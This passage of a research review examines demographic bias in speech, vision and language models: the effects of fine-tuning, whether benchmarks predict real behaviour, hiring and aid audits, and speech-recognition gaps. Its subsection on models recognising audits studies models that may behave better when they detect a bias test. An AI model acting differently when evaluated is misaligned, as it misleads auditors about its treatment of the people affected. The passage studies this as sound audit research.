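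They conclude that fine-tuning choices change the amount of hallucination but leave its distribution across nationalities essentially the same. The broad ranking is stable, with Asian names always first and European names second, but the proportions change. The Asian rate was about twice the European rate after full fine-tuning and nearly four times after training the last layer. *AdvSumm* (2025) reports that adversarial training, a more direct approach, reduced the rates for Asian countries below BART's, with slight increases for a few pairs of countries.

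Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, found that the fine-tuning method had a similar effect on political bias. They compared the balance of left- and right-leaning opinions in a set of tweets with the balance in the summary. Full fine-tuning amplified the bias of the pre-trained models. Training fewer weights produced less bias, provided that the training tweets covered diverse topics.

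### Gaps between speakers, layer by layer

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a speech model performance gaps appear. They tested eight models, including versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and Whisper's encoder. They froze each model and trained probes on every layer. Each probe was a single linear layer that predicted either the transcript or the speaker's identity from that layer's representations. Such a simple probe has little capacity to learn biases of its own.

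The experiments used two collections of recordings made for measuring bias. Sonos has 166 hours of speech from 1,038 speakers, with labels for age, gender, dialect and whether English is the speaker's native language. Fair-speech has 56 hours from 593 speakers, and its labels also cover ethnicity and socioeconomic background. Its recordings are not labelled by individual speaker, so only Sonos could be used for the identification test.

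To calculate the bias score, the researchers subtracted the overall error rate from each group's rate, then averaged the sizes of the differences. If the error rate were 18% for native speakers, 26% for non-native speakers and 20% overall, the differences would be −2 and +6 points, giving a bias score of 4.

Gaps appeared from the first layers in both tasks. Transcription was worst for non-native speakers and children, and identification was worst for children and women. A wav2vec model pre-trained only on French showed the same pattern for non-native speakers of English as models pre-trained on English, so bias toward native English in the pre-training recordings cannot be the whole cause.

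Identification was most accurate in the earliest layers, where its gaps were smallest. The gaps grew as later layers lost information about the speaker. Transcription, by contrast, was most accurate in later layers, where its gaps were at or near their largest.

Herron and colleagues suggest that the models learn features of a whole utterance, which help to identify a speaker, about equally well for everyone. They learn the local details of sound needed for transcription better for some groups than for others. Arithmetic may also contribute, as these invented error rates show:

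| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, early layer | 96% | 98% | 2 points |
| Transcription, late layer | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Identification, early layer | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Identification, late layer | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

There is little room for a gap when a probe fails or works for nearly everyone. Transcription probes start out failing for nearly everyone and identification probes start out working for nearly everyone, so in both tasks a gap can open as the error rate moves towards the middle of its range. Herron and colleagues did not test how much of the pattern this explains, but it fits their observation that in some models the transcription gap shrank slightly just before the most accurate layer.

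### Fine-tuning the speech models

Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to transcribe English recordings from the public Common Voice collection and repeated the probes on the bias datasets. Overall accuracy improved, particularly in the later layers, but the gaps hardly changed. They also added a fairness method that trains the middle layers to identify speakers and the later layers to hide who is speaking, but it made little difference.

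They infer that pre-training establishes the gaps and that fine-tuning cannot easily remove them. The first claim is uncertain because they did not probe an untrained network. If an untrained network showed the same gaps, the cause would be the recordings or the difficulty of the speech. They themselves consider it likely that some groups are inherently harder to model in these data. Fine-tuning also used general recordings rather than ones chosen to include more children or non-native speakers.

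A companion study offers a reason why a new classifier may not be enough. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can encode a group's phonemes (individual speech sounds) badly. It can shift them to a different position or scatter them more widely.

Suppose a model encodes each spoken phoneme as one number. For most speakers, two phonemes centre on 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a classifier that divides them at 5 misclassifies 0.6% of them. If another group's phonemes centre on 4 and 14, the same classifier misclassifies 31% of that group's first phoneme, but moving the boundary to 9 restores the original accuracy. If that group's phonemes instead centre on 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 6, the error rate is 20% and moving the boundary cannot reduce it.

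Herron and colleagues looked for shifts by training probes on one group at a time. This sometimes helped that group, which is evidence of some shifting, but the groups with the best and worst results almost always stayed the same. They then measured scatter as the distance between a speaker's examples of a phoneme and their nearest neighbours. Groups with more scatter also had worse phoneme recognition. The fairness method changed neither result. This is less surprising given that ordinary fine-tuning for transcription already discards most information about the speaker, and hiding a speaker's identity doesn't make their phonemes any clearer.

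### Speech data that include the affected group

Fine-tuning can narrow gaps in speech recognition accuracy between groups when the data include speakers the model recognizes poorly. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) used 40 hours of conversations covering 26 accent groups. They trained adapters on two families of speech models, once in the ordinary way and once with a combination of fairness methods, one of which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error.

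| Model | Average word error rate: before, ordinary, fairness | Gap between best and worst accents: before, ordinary, fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3%, 26.7%, 24.1% | 114.0, 30.1, 30.8 points |
| Whisper small | 67.8%, 32.9%, 30.3% | 120.5, 39.4, 45.1 points |
| Seamless large | 65.3%, 29.4%, 27.1% | 52.7, 43.3, 37.6 points |
| Seamless medium | 67.2%, 40.5%, 29.0% | 42.5, 50.8, 29.0 points |

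For Whisper, the accented recordings seem to have mattered more than the fairness methods. The combination lowered the average error in all five Whisper sizes but left a wider gap than ordinary fine-tuning in four of them. In Seamless medium, ordinary fine-tuning widened the gap and the fairness methods narrowed it.

A gap of 114 points is possible because a system that inserts many wrong words can make more errors than there are words in the speech. Part of Whisper's improvement may therefore come from inserting fewer wrong words for a few accents, with less change in how well it encodes their sounds. Even after the improvement, the gap in Whisper large was wider than its average error rate.

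Task data can also create a gap between groups. In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues trained emotion classifiers on 15 speech models and six datasets. On one Mandarin podcast dataset, the classifiers recognised happiness much better in women and neutral speech much better in men with almost every speech model. Such gaps tended to follow differences in how often women and men were given each emotion label in the training data. Upstream association scores predicted the gaps poorly, with correlations ranging from −0.58 to 0.56. This disagrees with Slaughter and colleagues, whose emotion classifiers tended to favour the same groups as the speech models. Lin and colleagues point out that they used more training data and compared the sizes of the biases as well as their directions.

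### Adapters on a frozen chest X-ray model

A hospital that cannot retrain a foundation model can still choose what to build on top of it. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to adapt Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model, while keeping its weights frozen. The simplest was a linear classifier on the model's final summary of the image. The second added a small network with a hidden layer. The third, attention pooling, had about 38 million trainable weights and learned which parts of the image to use from four of the model's layers.

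They trained each on 332,249 images to recognise eight findings, such as pneumonia. For the test, they resampled the images so that the groups had equal sizes and disease rates. Attention pooling was the most accurate for all eight findings. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the linear classifier.

Better overall accuracy did not reliably narrow the gaps. Attention pooling reduced racial disparities for lung lesions but increased them for pneumonia. Disparities by sex also showed no consistent trend. Only the gaps between frontal and side imaging views generally shrank as the adapters became more complex, though the gap for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, grew.

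The researchers also tested how well a classifier could recover each patient's race from the adapted representations. When attention pooling used only early layers, race was hardest to recover (AUC of 0.86 to 0.88), yet the performance gaps were among the largest. With late layers, the AUC rose to about 0.95, but the gaps were not systematically larger. This is consistent with the total variation bound, which limits how much unfairness is possible but does not predict how much occurs. An auditor who measured only how much Rad-DINO encodes race would have learned little about which patients get worse diagnoses.

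AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients within a group, so two groups can have the same AUC but different rates of missed disease when a hospital applies one threshold to everyone.

### Why the results disagree

Fine-tuning may correct a learned association more easily than a poor encoding. A classifier that links gender to bags under the eyes can already detect both features, and it needs counterexamples to break the link. If a speech model's representations of a child's phonemes are scattered, they may lack the information needed to tell the phonemes apart, in which case fine-tuning has to teach the model to extract that information from the sound.

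The contrast is plausible, but no study here has tested both kinds of bias in the same model with the same fine-tuning data. The contrast also has exceptions. Wang and Russakovsky corrected performance gaps for unfamiliar varieties by adding a few more pictures, and Swain and colleagues narrowed the gaps between accents. In text, Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies of women and men hardly changed the classifier's biases.

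Researchers have tested some of the other explanations, mostly in images and text:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Tested in images, where more data usually helped; Herron and colleagues did not vary it |
| Content of the data | Tested in images and accented speech; no direct comparison of general and targeted speech data |
| Number of layers trained | Tested in images and summaries, with opposite results; Rad-DINO stayed frozen throughout |
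| Choice of measure | Not tested by applying the same measure across these studies |

Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers probably explain why Salman and colleagues found biases that persisted on clean data. Frozen layers cannot be the full explanation, because the link between age and gender in the face experiment survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces, more than twice the number that removed the difference for bags under the eyes. Using the same task at both stages may have helped the link survive, but neither team tested this.

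The effect of training more layers depends on the new data. Full fine-tuning gives a network more opportunity to unlearn a shortcut when the pictures are balanced, but it also gives a language model more opportunity to learn to invent facts when the summaries are noisy. For CLIP models joined to a language model, the convergence that Ramos and colleagues propose may also explain the effect.

For speech, the most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on general recordings and the other on an equal amount of targeted recordings, then test both with the layer-by-layer probes and an ordinary transcription test. If targeted recordings reduced the scatter of children's phonemes, the gaps that Herron and colleagues found would be a data problem that a developer could fix. Otherwise, the developer would have to change the pre-training or find out what makes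 the recordings hard to model.

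## Tests of whether benchmark scores predict behaviour on real tasks

According to *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), Google and Anthropic both described a lower score on BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, as an improvement in bias over earlier models. To find out whether such improvements carry over to products built by prompting a model, several teams have given the same models both an artificial test and a more realistic task. In both text and speech, the artificial tests have mostly been poor predictors of behaviour on the realistic tasks. None of these studies altered a model's pre-training, so they show whether one test predicts another but not whether pre-training caused the bias.

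### Matched-pair audits

In a matched-pair audit, a researcher gives a model identical cases that differ in one social signal, usually a person's name. The method comes from studies of employers, such as a 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which racially suggestive names on fictitious résumés substantially changed how often employers called back. If a model scores the same résumés higher under one set of names than under another, the names must have caused the difference. But race may not be the reason, because a name can also suggest class or foreign origin.

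The method works only if every group's names appear on the same cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that one of their own tests broke this rule. After they reworded an instruction, job applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with White names 3.43. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, these had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications given White names. When they compared the same applications, the new wording had almost no effect on the difference between the groups.

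### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, published in August 2026, measured associations and decisions in the same eight models. The study used ten elite surnames concentrated in Santiago's wealthy neighbourhoods, ten common surnames and ten rare ones. It included the rare surnames to check whether models respond to status or just to unusual names.

The study measured association by having each model divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige, and among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles for academic selection, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared in three versions, with an elite surname, a common surname and no name. Including some smaller tests, there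 were 1,032 prompts per model and 8,256 responses in total.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations | Passed equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
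| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. All eight models also gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones, so how unusual a surname is does not explain the result. The effects on decisions were close to zero in most models.

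The last column is needed because an ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is absent, since a small or noisy study will often miss a real one. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, here 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. One test checks whether the effect is below the upper limit, and another checks whether it is above the lower limit. If both results are significant, the researcher can rule out an effect that large or larger. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the limits.

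GPT-5.4 Nano shows the difference between the two kinds of test. Its effect was not significantly different from zero, but the 95% interval ran from about −0.19 to 0.12 standard deviations, so an effect larger than 0.10 remained possible. Llama 4 Maverick had the only effect significantly different from zero (p = 0.040), a slight advantage for elite surnames, but one such result among eight models could easily be chance.

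Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.201 (p = 0.633), but eight models are too few to estimate the relation precisely. The 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. The estimate also depends on the units. The 0.201 figure uses raw score points, and about 70% of the variation in those comes from the two GPT models, whose effects are the least precisely measured. The standardised effects in the table give a correlation of −0.19.

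Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had the strongest associations but almost no effect on decisions, so an auditor who inferred discrimination from their association scores would have been wrong about this task. GPT-5.4 Mini also showed a strong association when forced to choose, but when the prompt allowed models to answer that a surname was not enough information, it always did so.

The evidence in the profiles may explain why the associations had so little influence. Sivakumar and colleagues likewise found much smaller gender effects in sentences whose grammar settled the answer. A smaller set of Chilean prompts left out the instructions on how to weigh the evidence but still supplied the evidence itself. These prompts also showed no significant advantage for elite surnames after correction for multiple tests. The study did not include its planned repeat runs or English-language version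 because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

### Short tests and longer writing

Lum and colleagues compared a short, artificial benchmark, a type they call a "trick test", with three writing tasks. In the benchmark, the researchers give a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compare the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations and collected 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task.

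They calculated three scores. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction. Skew is the average lean towards men, and the stereotype score is the average lean towards whichever gender is stereotypical for the job. Suppose a model makes 80% of surgeons male and 80% of nurses female. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.6, but its skew is zero because the two leans cancel out.

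The table shows the rank correlations between the benchmark and each writing task across seven models:

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Across the nine comparisons, the benchmark never identified the model that was least biased in the writing task, while random choice would have done so about once.

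Seven models are too few to show that the benchmark is useless, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant. All seven also belong to two older families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. The benchmark itself may be particularly weak, because "Accountant is" seldom continues with "he" or "his", so the score probably depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities.

But the writing tasks did not predict each other either. Their correlations, averaged over the three scores, were between 0.04 and 0.18, so a firm that replaced the benchmark with a test on bedtime stories would still learn little about the model's English exercises.

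Lum and colleagues also found no clear relation across occupations within the Llama 2 models, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues found very high correlations under prompting. A likely reason is that Sivakumar and colleagues asked nearly the same question in both tests.

### Training speech models to pass a bias test

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, changed how three speech models scored on one bias test, then looked for changes elsewhere. The models take a recording and a written prompt as input and output text.

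In one test, Spoken StereoSet, a voice says something like "I walked into my kitchen" and the model picks a continuation. For a woman's voice, the stereotyped choice is about getting dinner to the table and the anti-stereotyped one is about drinking a beer. In the other test, SAGE, which is about jobs, a man's voice might say "I am going to be late", and the prompt asks whether the nurse or the doctor was late.

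The researchers trained LoRA add-ons in the language part of each model and left the speech encoder unchanged. On new questions from the test used in training, the models became nearly perfect. Qwen2-Audio, for example, chose the anti-stereotyped continuation at least 99% of the time. The table shows how often models gave anti-stereotyped answers on SAGE before and after they had learned to give them on Spoken StereoSet:

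| Model | Women's voices, before | Women's voices, after | Men's voices, before | Men's voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 23% | 25% | 27% | 53% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 17% | 30% | 28% | 35% |
| LTU-AS | 37% | 30% | 47% | 28% |

Each figure comes from about 60 questions, so changes of less than roughly 16 points could be due to chance, but the large changes went in opposite directions. Training LLaMA-Omni on stereotyped answers raised its share of anti-stereotyped answers for women's voices from 17% to 33%, almost the same effect as training it against stereotyped answers. After being trained to choose the neutral answer on SAGE, LLaMA-Omni answered more than 70% of Spoken StereoSet questions with "D: None of the above", although the questions had only three options.

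The researchers then tested the models on four open-ended tasks, using ten male and ten female synthetic voices. The models advised a speaker who cried after work, suggested a career in medicine, decided whether to promote a secretary to a senior executive post, and told a bedtime story about the speaker. A language model graded the answers without being told the speaker's gender. Anti-stereotype training shifted some qualities of the answers slightly in the intended direction, such as how strongly the model endorsed the speaker as a leader. Other qualities, such as emotional support, sometimes shifted in the opposite direction. The models still suggested nursing to some female voices where they suggested administrative or leadership roles to male ones.

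With ten voices per gender and one answer per voice, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. The training also taught a narrow skill, and scores reached through such training may be less informative than scores reached without it. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a developer can train a model to near-perfect scores on a bias test without making its other answers reliably fairer.

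### Bias in open-ended answers

Bias appears in realistic output. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played real recordings to 12 audio models and let them answer freely. To test for gender bias, they used recordings of 91 actors reading the same sentences. To test for accent bias, they used recordings of 406 people, with six native languages between them, reading the same paragraph. A language model then extracted details such as hobbies and occupations from the answers.

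The bias score measures how much the distribution of these details differs between groups. With two groups, it is the total variation distance multiplied by 100. If a model recommended cooking to 40% of women and 30% of men, and hiking to everyone else, it would score 10. These are the averages across the 12 models:

| Task | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
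| Profile a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Assess a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Every model showed significant gender differences in the first four tasks. DeSTA, the most biased model, more often suggested cooking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men. Its score of 46 on hobbies is a distance of 0.46, which means the distributions overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping.

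The accent results are less certain than they look from the averages, because only 19 of 60 were significant. A distance cannot be negative, so chance differences between small groups push it up. The low scores for job candidates do not show that the models are fair either, because most models gave nearly everyone average competence and pay. The story prompt required the model to state the character's gender, so a voice may have affected the gender first, and the model may then have chosen a stereotyped job to match.

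Bias can also affect how useful an answer is. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to ask three speech models the same questions in six English accents, with one male and one female voice per accent. Across all 2,880 answers, helpfulness ratings from a language model showed no significant effect of accent (p = 0.33). In the same model's pairwise comparisons, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142. Average ratings ranged from 3.15 out of 5 for answers to the Eastern European woman's voice to 3.62 for answers to the southern British woman's.

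Eighteen human raters, who did not know the speakers' accents, found clearer differences. They judged answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than answers to US voices. The answers stayed polite, and the poor ones were mostly short and generic. An auditor who only asked the models to name the speaker's accent would have missed this difference, because the models were right 19% of the time, barely above chance.

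The study used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so it cannot separate the effect of an accent from the quirks of one speaker or of the voice cloning. Misheard questions may also have affected the results for one model, LFM2-Audio. Its transcription error rate was 57% for Eastern European voices and 15% for southern British ones, though some of the errors occurred because it answered the question instead of transcribing it.

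For text, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports tests that swapped the names of countries, politicians and companies in sentences whose correct label did not depend on the name. Sixteen models consistently judged Western countries more favourably than countries of the Global South. The researchers also compared results on invented sentences with results on real news, social media posts and fact-checking statements. In the two versions of Llama 3 70B that they report in most detail, the name biases in invented and real text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98, so an artificial test can predict results on real text when the task is the same. The bias scores divide each shift in judgement by the variation across names, so, like WEAT's effect size, they do not show how large the shift is.

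### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Matched-pair audits of hiring have produced conflicting results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit by Rozado of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another, with more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher.

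Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that an audit's format can produce such disagreements. The benchmark contains 600 requests for help with rent, medical costs or education. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them. The models rated Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale, but ranked them 0.067 positions lower. They rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants, with no significant difference in rankings.

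Lukk also compared transparent audits, in which requests differed only in the name, with disguised ones, in which the story varied too. The median model split the money equally in every transparent audit of race, but in 2% of disguised ones. The average racial gap rose from $36 in transparent audits to $121 in disguised ones. Some of that rise may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random differences cannot cancel out. There are almost no random differences when a model splits the money equally. The reason people needed money mattered more than race, since those who had lost work through no fault of their own received $469 more than those who had made a choice such as quitting.

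Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in the three fields and three formats. If no real differences existed, about two of the 36 would still be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the researchers corrected for multiple testing and found no significant differences.

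Their test differed from Lukk's because it let models give tied ranks. When they ran Lukk's materials on their five models, the results were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may therefore depend on the subject, the materials or the rule on ties.

In disguised rankings, listing an application first improved the applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

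### When models recognise an audit

A model that recognises a bias test may behave better than it would in use. To study this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible answers and once without. These are the shares of requests that models called a test of fairness or bias:

| How the four applications differed | With a list of answers | In the model's own words |
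|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality (disguised) | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

Models nearly always recognised the transparent audits. The disguise seems to have worked, because the 70% in the third row is no higher than the 74% for requests with no racial contrast. The false alarms in that 74% suggest that the list itself prompted the answer.

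Lukk suggests that models split money equally because they detect an audit or have learned to respond well to similar prompts. In support, Lukk notes that they rarely did so when requests differed in the cause of the need. But the cause is relevant to who deserves help, so a model has a reason to divide the money unevenly. Vohra and Ravikiran's comparison of hobbies is a better control, and models tied those applications every time, as they did when only race differed. However, models called the hobby comparisons bias tests too, so they may have tied the applications either because they recognised a test or because identical applications deserve the same rank.

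### What a null result establishes

A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The last estimate was not significantly different from zero, so their audit could easily miss effects of this size.

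Their strongest null result is in hiring, where adding 12,000 ranked applications let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. That limit is below the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian claimants. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage. In ratings, there were signs of a small advantage for Black applicants, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Both 95% intervals excluded zero before the correction for multiple tests, so the 36 effects may not all be zero even though none remained significant after it.

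A null result is more convincing when a separate test shows that the model can detect the social signal. The Chilean surname study included such a test and found that Gemini 3.6 Flash clearly associated elite surnames with status, even though the surnames did not affect its decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models recognised race from names. A null result for names also would not cover dialect, photographs or voices.

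Switching on a model's reasoning can also change the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly kept reasoning off, but when they switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Whether an effect is small enough to ignore depends on how the customer uses the scores. Suppose two equally qualified groups have normally distributed scores, and a model lowers one group's scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the limit in the Chilean study. If the customer interviews the top 10% of the other group, the same cut-off admits about 8.4% of the disadvantaged group, so the ratio of interview rates is 0.84. If the customer interviews only the top 1%, the ratio falls to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

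## Deployed systems and applications that share one model

Speech recognition is one of the best-documented cases of bias in deployed products, because anyone can send recordings to a commercial service and compare its transcripts with a human's. These comparisons have found large gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers but have seldom identified the causes. Another concern is that when many products share a model, they may all fail the same person.

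### Racial gaps in speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. It compared 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by age, gender and length. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five services had a large gap. The error rate was above 50%, which makes a transcript hardly usable, for 23% of Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of white speakers'.

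Dialect seems to explain part of the gap. Error rates rose with the number of African American English features in a recording. Black speakers in Rochester used few of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, classes the racial gap as a risk that the five companies did not disclose before or after the study.

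The companies have updated their systems since then, and later tests of commercial services have been much smaller. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of four services on word lists, with four speakers from each of four ethnic groups. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of nurses' home visits. Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and two Amazon systems were all less accurate for Black patients, but the 860 utterances came from only five Black and five white patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* gives the median error rates for Amazon's general service.

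*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison by race, tested nine models that anyone can download on Fair-Speech, a dataset in which US speakers read the same set of prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models, and the gap with white speakers was significant in eight.

| Study | System | Black speakers | White speakers |
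|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Average of five services | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues | Average of four services | 20% | 15% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Amazon's general service (median) | 50% | 33% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% |

The rows do not form a trend, because reading a prompt aloud produces clearer speech than an interview or a nurse's visit. The last two rows show why a gap should be read alongside the error rates. Whisper-large-v3 had almost no gap, but it was less accurate than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B for both groups, and far less accurate for white speakers. A customer who wanted the fewest errors for Black speakers would choose the Qwen model, even though its error rate for them is three times its rate for white speakers.

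Gaps between accents have also lasted. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, mostly open models but also Google's Chirp-3. In each of eight datasets, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. With 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed slower improvement in the other six. The systems also come from developers with different aims. The largest setback, 65 points, came with MMS, which Meta built to cover more languages.

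*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) used 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers to measure how many extra errors speech recognition models made when a speaker left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", or shortened a final consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

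### Gaps that come from the test recordings

Part of a measured gap may come from the recordings rather than the system. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be African American. An earlier study of the same collection found that the error rate for men was twice that for women. A comparison by race alone can therefore include a gender gap, and vice versa. In the 2020 study, the Black and white speakers came from separate collections of interviews, so differences in recording quality could have contributed to the gap.

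Small numbers of speakers are a more common problem. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number n needed in each group:

n > 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen significance level and the chance of detecting a real gap. A study needs about 35 speakers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap when σ is 15 points. Recording the same people more helps only a little. Koenecke and colleagues had enough speakers by this standard, but the home-nursing study and the 2022 test had far too few.

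### Why a gap rarely reveals its source

A commercial speech service may clean up the audio, pass it through a pre-trained model that the company has fine-tuned, and then use a language model to choose between similar-sounding words. Any of these steps could create or widen a gap in accuracy between groups of speakers, but outsiders see only the recording and the transcript, so they can't easily tell which step is responsible.

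Koenecke and colleagues tested possible causes of the racial gap in error rates. The services' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words each group used. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested public ones such as GPT-2 instead. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers' on average, although they did worse on phrases such as "he a pastor". The racial gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The researchers concluded that the problem lay in the acoustic models, which convert sound into likely speech sounds.

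That conclusion identifies the component responsible but not the stage of training. An acoustic model can perform poorly on a dialect because of its pre-training, the company's fine-tuning data, or both. Probes of open speech models have found gaps in the encoder before any fine-tuning, but outsiders cannot run such probes on a closed service.

When a hospital buys a transcription tool, the source of a bias affects whether the hospital can reduce it. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI scribes for nurses, distinguishes bias related to a speaker's dialect, accent or age, which fine-tuning can sometimes reduce, from bias in the system's training, which the hospital cannot change. In practice the two overlap, since a system may handle a dialect badly because its training data contained little of it. The hospital would have to try fine-tuning to find out whether it reduces a particular bias.

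To attribute a gap, an auditor would need three kinds of access:

- the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, to test both versions on the same recordings
- the make-up of the fine-tuning data by group, and ideally the ability to repeat the fine-tuning with a different mix
- a way to switch off the other parts of the product, such as noise reduction

For instance, if the gap were 8 points for the fine-tuned model alone and 12 points for the complete product, the surrounding software would account for the other 4 points.

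Open models already allow some of this. The two Granite models that Ginjala and colleagues tested have the same audio encoder but language models of different sizes. With the larger language model, the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest fell from 2.53 to 2.28 across ethnic groups but rose from 3.30 to 3.74 across accents. The shared encoder cannot explain these changes. Ginjala and colleagues conclude more broadly that the way a model compresses audio matters more for accents than the size of its language model. This is less certain because it relies on models from different developers, which also differ in their training data.

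### Many firms using one ranking

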